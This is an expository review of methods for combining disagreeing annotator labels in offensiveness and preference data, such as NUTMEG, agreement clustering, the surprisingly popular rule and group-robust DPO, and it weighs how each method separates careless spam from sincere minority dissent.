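Annotators' judgments of offensive language can't be checked against an independent reference, the way a diagnosis can be checked against a pathologist's label. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) propose using the judgment of the group that a statement targets, which may be a small minority of the annotators.

Their system has two parts. One predicts which group a text targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular annotator will find the text, on a scale from 0 to 4, using the annotator's demographic details and answers to a survey about online content. The researchers trained the second part on a dataset with five ratings per text, then combined the two parts to predict the ratings of annotators who belonged to the targeted group.

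The combined system predicted a targeted group's mean rating with an average error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. For individual members' ratings, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The system had more difficulty identifying the targeted groups, naming exactly the right ones in 58 of 100 sampled texts and being at least partly right in 81. Its predictions of individual ratings were among the least accurate for transgender annotators, with an average error above 1.24.

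These figures measure how well the system predicts what members of a group think. They cannot show that the majority is wrong, because the researchers assume that the group's judgment is the better standard. Their reasons are that members of the group bear the harm and are likely to have relevant experience.

The argument from experience is strongest for questions about meaning. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than annotators without that background. Whether a phrase is a threat or a song lyric is a matter of fact, and an annotator who recognises the lyric is right even if four others do not recognise it. In another study they cite, less experienced annotators were more likely to label text as hate speech, so insiders do not always object to more.

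The most direct evidence available of whether members of a group find a statement offensive is their own ratings, and other people's ratings are at best a guess. A majority vote of all annotators measures the most common opinion among annotators, which may differ from the group's. But members also disagree among themselves, and averaging their ratings can hide a minority within the group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against treating a group as having one opinion and recommend using the system to decide where to collect more ratings, rather than as a substitute for them.

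The argument from harm applies to what a platform should do with the statement. Those who bear the harm have a strong claim to influence that decision, but their ratings alone cannot determine how to weigh the harm against a speaker's interests. Some statements set two groups against each other, so both have this claim. Training a reward model on the group's average rating would build these choices into the model without anyone having stated them.

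### The Consensus Trap and careless dissent

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against majority voting in *The Consensus Trap*. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and conclude that the field wrongly treats disagreement as technical noise. In their view, methods such as Dawid–Skene, which model annotators as noisy sensors of a single truth, treat different perspectives as errors and exclude marginalised people. Their examples include annotators who are more likely to flag hate speech against their own racial group, and women who perceive risks on streets that men consider safe.

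These examples support the claim for questions where experience or values differ between groups, but the review does not measure how often dissenters are right. Of its 346 papers, 256 came from three conferences on human–computer interaction, cooperative work and the ethics of computing, and 18 came from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS after a stricter search. Researchers who publish on fairness and working conditions are more likely to study subjective tasks, so the papers probably over-represent cases where disagreement is meaningful.

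Much dissent on simple factual tasks looks more like carelessness. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated answers to more than 200,000 image-labelling tasks, such as deciding whether an object is a pedestrian. The main predictors of a vote against the majority were ambiguous images, differences between workers and fatigue during a shift. Fatigue probably doesn't change workers' values, so its link with dissent is good evidence that some of the dissent was error. Some annotators, like the spammers in DICES-350, never try to answer properly.

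Liao and colleagues then built a system that predicts which workers will disagree with the majority and cancels their assignments in advance. In simulations, it avoided 35 per cent of repeated answers while preserving more than 99.9 per cent of the majority's labels. The researchers used the majority's label as the standard, so this result does not show that the cancelled answers were wrong. If most workers had mistaken a partly hidden wheelchair user for an object, the system would have scored just as well by cancelling the assignment of the one worker who would have noticed. This risk is probably small for clear images of pedestrians but could be large for questions like the fever example.

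Annotators may also keep their dissent to themselves. Munir and colleagues describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants in order to avoid losing pay, and others who confirm a model's plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. An annotator who has noticed the overdose but expects a penalty for disagreeing may choose the fluent answer anyway. The dataset then records a unanimous vote, and reweighting the feedback later cannot recover the objection.

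## Methods that try to remove spam and keep dissent

A filter that uses only agreement between annotators cannot reliably tell a spammer from a dissenter. Developers can get more evidence from repeated questions, an abstain button or a trusted validation set. They can also use annotators' backgrounds, or ask annotators to predict how others will answer.

### NUTMEG and a separate truth for each group

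MACE, the model that explains every departure from the estimated truth as spamming, assumes one true answer per item. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, give each subgroup of annotators its own. If annotator $j$ belongs to group $k$, the chance of answer $a$ on item $i$ is

$$P_j(a \mid t_{ik}) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=t_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\zeta_j(a),$$

where $t_{ik}$ is the group's true answer, $\theta_j$ is the annotator's competence and $\zeta_j$ is the annotator's habit when spamming. NUTMEG can therefore give a sincere dissenter a competence near 1 if others in their group answer the same way. In return, the developers must assign every annotator to a group, for instance by age or occupation.

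Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators and 500 items. A fifth of the annotators formed a minority, which supplied about a quarter as many labels as the majority. On divisive items the two groups had opposite true answers, and spammers answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related methods recovered fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

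As the average spam rate rose from 0 to 25 per cent, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22 per cent on average. Even without spam, its accuracy was lower for the minority than for the majority, which the researchers attribute mainly to sparse data. Each item had only five labels, so about 33 per cent of items had no label from the minority and 41 per cent had exactly one. A single minority label becomes the minority's estimated answer even if it was a random click, because the model does not use the majority's answer as evidence about the minority's.

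When an item has no minority label, NUTMEG infers the minority's answer from how the minority usually answered other items with the same majority answer. If the groups differ on a fifth of items, the minority usually agrees with the majority, so NUTMEG misses the minority's dissent on every divisive item that no minority annotator labelled. Collecting more labels per item helps, but a small minority needs many of them. In a second simulation with 10 per cent spam, five labels per item gave 92 per cent accuracy for a minority of 30 per cent, but a minority of 10 per cent would have needed more than 15.

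The results on real data were mixed. POPQUORN contains ratings of politeness and offensiveness along with the annotators' demographic details. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each group's labels and compared the predictions with the ratings of new annotators. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the predictions did not differ significantly. The researchers think that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to demographic group, such as whether vulgar language makes an encouraging remark offensive.

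NUTMEG could fail on the fever question in the same way. If the developers recorded only age and gender, the model would group the pharmacist with people who mostly chose the fluent answer, and would treat the objection as spam. Recording occupations would help only if several pharmacists labelled the same items. If a group's only member uses two labels equally often, that person's labels are equally probable at every level of competence. Even with enough pharmacists, NUTMEG would give one answer as true for pharmacists and another as true for everyone else, although only one of the doses is safe.

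### Clustering annotators by agreement

Many datasets contain no background information. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting* (a different paper from the earlier one of that title), need only an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement rate, for every pair of annotators on the items both labelled.
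2. Use one minus kappa as the distance between the two, and group nearby annotators with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster, so that each item has one label per cluster.
4. Train a model to predict every cluster's label.

The version with a separate output for each cluster scored higher than a model trained on majority votes in all 15 datasets tested. The datasets were mostly of African languages and covered sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Performance was measured by macro F1, which averages a score for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

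The three largest gains are measured against majority-vote models that had apparently learned nothing. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the score rose from 23.5 to 62.5, but 55 per cent of those texts are negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would score about 23.7. The baselines for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match the score for always giving the most common label. Some of the other gains are substantial, but the failed baselines inflate the average gain.

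The evaluation also can't show that clustering preserved dissent. Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against the majority's labels, so a model that had lost every minority view could still have received a perfect score.

The method has no term for reliability, so it would treat coordinated spammers as a group with a shared viewpoint. Suppose three of 30 annotators are accounts running the same script, which always picks the longer response. They agree perfectly, so the distance between them is zero, and they could easily form their own cluster. With three clusters, a tenth of the annotators would then control a third of the final vote. Three pharmacists who object to the same doses would produce the same pattern of agreement, so the algorithm has no basis for treating the two groups differently. Annotators who click at random would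 not form such a tight cluster, but k-means would still assign them to clusters, where their labels would add noise.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and choose the answer that is more common than people predicted. This rule can overturn a majority on a single question, without demographic details or a record of past answers.

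Suppose 100 annotators compare a fluent answer A, which gives a dangerous dose, with a clumsy answer B. Only 35 choose B, but on average the annotators predicted that 20 would. The rule selects B because it is more popular than predicted.

The following model shows why the prediction is too low. Suppose A is dangerous in a third of such comparisons, and 35 per cent of annotators choose B when A is dangerous, but only 10 per cent do when it is safe. The annotators know these figures but not which case they are in, so they treat their own impression as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who chose A puts the chance of a dangerous dose at 27 per cent and expects about 17 per cent to choose B. Someone who chose B puts it at 64 per cent and expects about 26 per cent. If the dose is dangerous, the average prediction is 20 per cent, below the true 35 per cent, because every annotator allows for the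 possibility that A is safe and few people choose B. If the dose is safe, 10 per cent choose B against an average prediction of about 18 per cent, and the rule correctly selects A.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule selects the right answer when there are two possible answers and an unlimited number of ideal respondents, who reason as this model assumes and receive independent evidence. They also prove that no method can guarantee the right answer from votes and stated confidence alone, even with ideal respondents.

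They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48 per cent fewer on state capitals, but only 14 per cent fewer on trivia. The trivia respondents came from Mechanical Turk, and for most items they predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

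The artworks resemble the rare cancerous cells that most raters missed. People assumed that expensive works were uncommon, and majority voting amplified the effect of this shared assumption. For a work worth $100,000, an art professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 to about 25 per cent. The rule could also help identify dangerous doses if annotators underestimate how many of their colleagues notice them.

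Later tests were less favourable. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked students to forecast American football games. The rule was right 51.4 per cent of the time and the majority 53.9 per cent. Among students who did well on a test of football knowledge, the rule was right 60.2 per cent of the time and the majority 59.0 per cent. The rule also had a small lead among basketball enthusiasts forecasting basketball games. These differences are only a few games each, but they fit the theory, since the rule can only bring out knowledge that some respondents have.

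Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) point out in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* that the guarantee covers only two possible answers. Their method allows more. It asks people for probabilities, and asks some of them to predict the average probability others will give. In an experiment on the prices of digital collectibles, it did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. But it also needs most people's information to be roughly independent, and that condition fails if everyone relied on the same few sources, as when annotators all learned the same wrong dose limit.

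The rule is also much easier to manipulate than a majority vote. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule assumes people do not answer strategically. In the earlier case, A is safe and 10 of 100 annotators choose B. If seven of the others switch to B and predict that nobody else will choose it, B wins because it has 17 per cent of the votes against an average prediction of 16.4 per cent. For B to win a majority vote, 41 annotators would have to switch. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a formula that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, though a payment may not deter someone who wants to corrupt the model.

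Questions of taste have no correct answer for the rule to identify. If 35 per cent of people prefer blunt answers and the crowd predicts 20 per cent, the rule selects the blunt answer, although 65 per cent prefer the gentle one. The result shows only that people underestimated how many prefer bluntness.

The rule has rarely been used on preference labels so far. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended it from single answers to rankings. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, released 12,384 responses in which people ranked or selected countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Most responses also include predictions of what others would say. When people ranked four paintings and predicted the most common ranking, the average correlation with the true order was −0.10 for ordinary voting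 rules and 0.56 for the surprisingly popular version. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan suggest using the data to train reward models but did not try it. All three topics have a correct order, but many comparisons of model responses do not.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

Surprising popularity requires an extra question for every label. Group-robust training uses ordinary labels, provided the developers know which group each one came from. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest group loss instead of the average:

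$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\pi),$$

where $L_g(\pi)$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s labels. During training, each group has a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, so the groups that the model fits worst have the most effect on it. The prompt also names the group, which allows the model to learn different answers for different groups.

This reverses what a redescending loss does. Suppose that 80 annotators in one group choose A, 20 in another choose B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8. The table shows how much one label for B counts relative to one label for A.

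| Method | Weight of a B label relative to an A label |
|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO, influence formula, γ = 2 | 0.25 |
| Hölder-DPO, loss used in training, γ = 2 | 1 |
| DPO | 4 |
| Group-robust DPO, groups weighted equally | 16 |
| Group-robust DPO, smaller group's weight raised to 0.8 | 64 |

If the model isn't told which group a label came from, these differences also change the probability it learns for A. With DPO this probability settles at 0.8, and the default Hölder-DPO loss pushes it towards 1. With group-robust DPO it settles at 0.5, where the two groups' losses are equal, however small the second group is.

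Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on opinion data from groups around the world. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group may lower average performance. They treat robustness to label noise as a separate problem.

Noise is a serious problem for this objective. For example, two of 100 annotators might click at random, and the developers might happen to record them as a separate group. No model can predict random clicks better than a coin toss, so this group's loss is lowest at a probability of 0.5. If the other 98 all prefer A and the model cannot see the groups, the worst-group loss is also lowest at 0.5, which leaves the model undecided even though everyone else agreed. If the prompt does name the group, the random clickers' loss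 still cannot fall below that of a coin toss, so their weight keeps growing while the others' weight shrinks.

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained classifiers on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20 per cent of the labels flipped in one of the large groups. Group-robust training concentrated entirely on the noisy group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the method proposed in the paper, which favours the groups whose training most reduces the average loss across all groups.

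That alternative protects against noise but gives less protection to a minority with different values. It counts every group equally, whatever its size, but a group can lose weight when most other groups disagree with it. Suppose four groups want gentle answers, a fifth wants blunt ones, and the model starts with no preference. Training on the fifth group's labels raises the other four groups' losses, so the method would at first lower the fifth group's weight, even if all its labels were sincere.

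### Combining the two kinds of robustness

Several methods raise the weight of neglected examples while trying to leave errors out. *DORO* (2021) starts from an experiment on criminal-justice records. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels in a cleaned version of the data barely affected ordinary training, but it made training on high-loss examples far less accurate and very unstable. The method therefore discards the examples with the highest losses and raises the weight of the remaining high-loss examples. *Contextures* (2025), which describes the same experiment, acknowledges the objection that high-loss examples are not necessarily outliers. A correct warning about a dose could easily have one of the highest losses in a batch, and DORO would then discard it before raising any weights.

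*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) raises the weight only of groups that a simple rule can pick out from the examples' features. Random errors follow no simple rule, so they gain no weight. On two image datasets with added label noise, the method clearly outperformed approaches that raised the weight of every high-loss example. Systematic errors can still gain weight. For example, if most labels on examples that mention a medicine dose are wrong, the method could raise the weight of all those examples, because a simple rule can pick them out.

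Giving more weight to high-loss examples can work even when some labels are wrong. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), researchers flipped 10 or 20 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and upweighting high-loss examples still worked better than upweighting random ones. They explain that the loss on a mislabelled example fluctuates during training, while the loss on an under-represented kind of example stays high, so the under-represented kind gains weight more consistently. This could help to separate careless clicks from steady dissent, but a misconception shared by a small group of annotators would also produce a steadily high loss.

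None of these three methods was designed for preference labels. ROPO, described earlier, comes closer because it combines a robust loss with a small DPO component meant to preserve minority preferences. However, it does not identify groups or guarantee any of them a share of influence.

### Predicting the split instead of the winner

Developers can also train a model to predict how many people would prefer each response. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, approximate this without collecting more human labels. For each comparison they ask a language model for ten judgments, sampled with some randomness to imitate a varied group. If $s$ of the $n$ judgments favour one response, they compute

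$$m = \frac{|s - n/2|}{n/2},$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The reward model's loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$. The model therefore learns a wider gap between scores where the simulated group agrees.

They tested this on 150 comparisons, for which three annotators estimated how ten people would split. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, it hardly changed (0.802 to 0.799). The improvement is modest, and the results varied by dataset. On PRISM the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658, but on WebGPT, a set of answers to factual questions, it fell from 0.677 to 0.637.

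The formula measures how much the simulated judges agree with each other, but not which answer they prefer. If all ten choose the fluent answer with the dangerous dose and the one human label is for the safe answer, $m$ is still 1. When the two scores are equal, the human label's weight then rises from 0.50 to 0.73. As a side effect, the loss gives a lone dissenting label extra influence, whether it reflects a real objection or a careless click.

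The test may also understate dissent, because the three annotators estimated other people's votes. In the worked example of the surprisingly popular rule, annotators expected 20 per cent to choose the safe answer, but 35 per cent did. On such a test, a reward model that predicted the expected 20 per cent would score better than one that predicted the actual 35 per cent. Padmakumar and colleagues report evidence that such estimates are more reliable than asking each annotator directly, which is plausible with only three annotators. With a larger panel, developers could count the votes and compare them with the estimates.

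### When the model has to give one answer

A model that perfectly predicts how users are split still needs a rule for choosing what to write. Suppose that 65 per cent of users prefer a gentle answer and 35 per cent a blunt one, and the model does not know which kind of user is asking. If it always writes gently, 65 per cent of users get the style they want. If it chooses at random in the same proportions as the users, the figure falls to $0.65^2 + 0.35^2$, or about 55 per cent, but the disappointment is spread more evenly because users who prefer blunt answers sometimes get one. Asking users which style they prefer would avoid this trade-off, but it would require an extra question.

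For the fever question, choosing an answer at random to match the annotators' split would be reckless. If 65 per cent of them preferred the dangerous dose, the model would recommend it to 65 per cent of parents. The predicted split is useful here mainly as a warning to consult a dosing table before the model gives either answer.

When annotators compare a fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose with a clumsy answer that gives a safe one, the best response may be a third that they never saw, such as one that gives the correct dose in clear and reassuring language. The comparison doesn't include a label for that response, so someone has to write it and collect new judgments.
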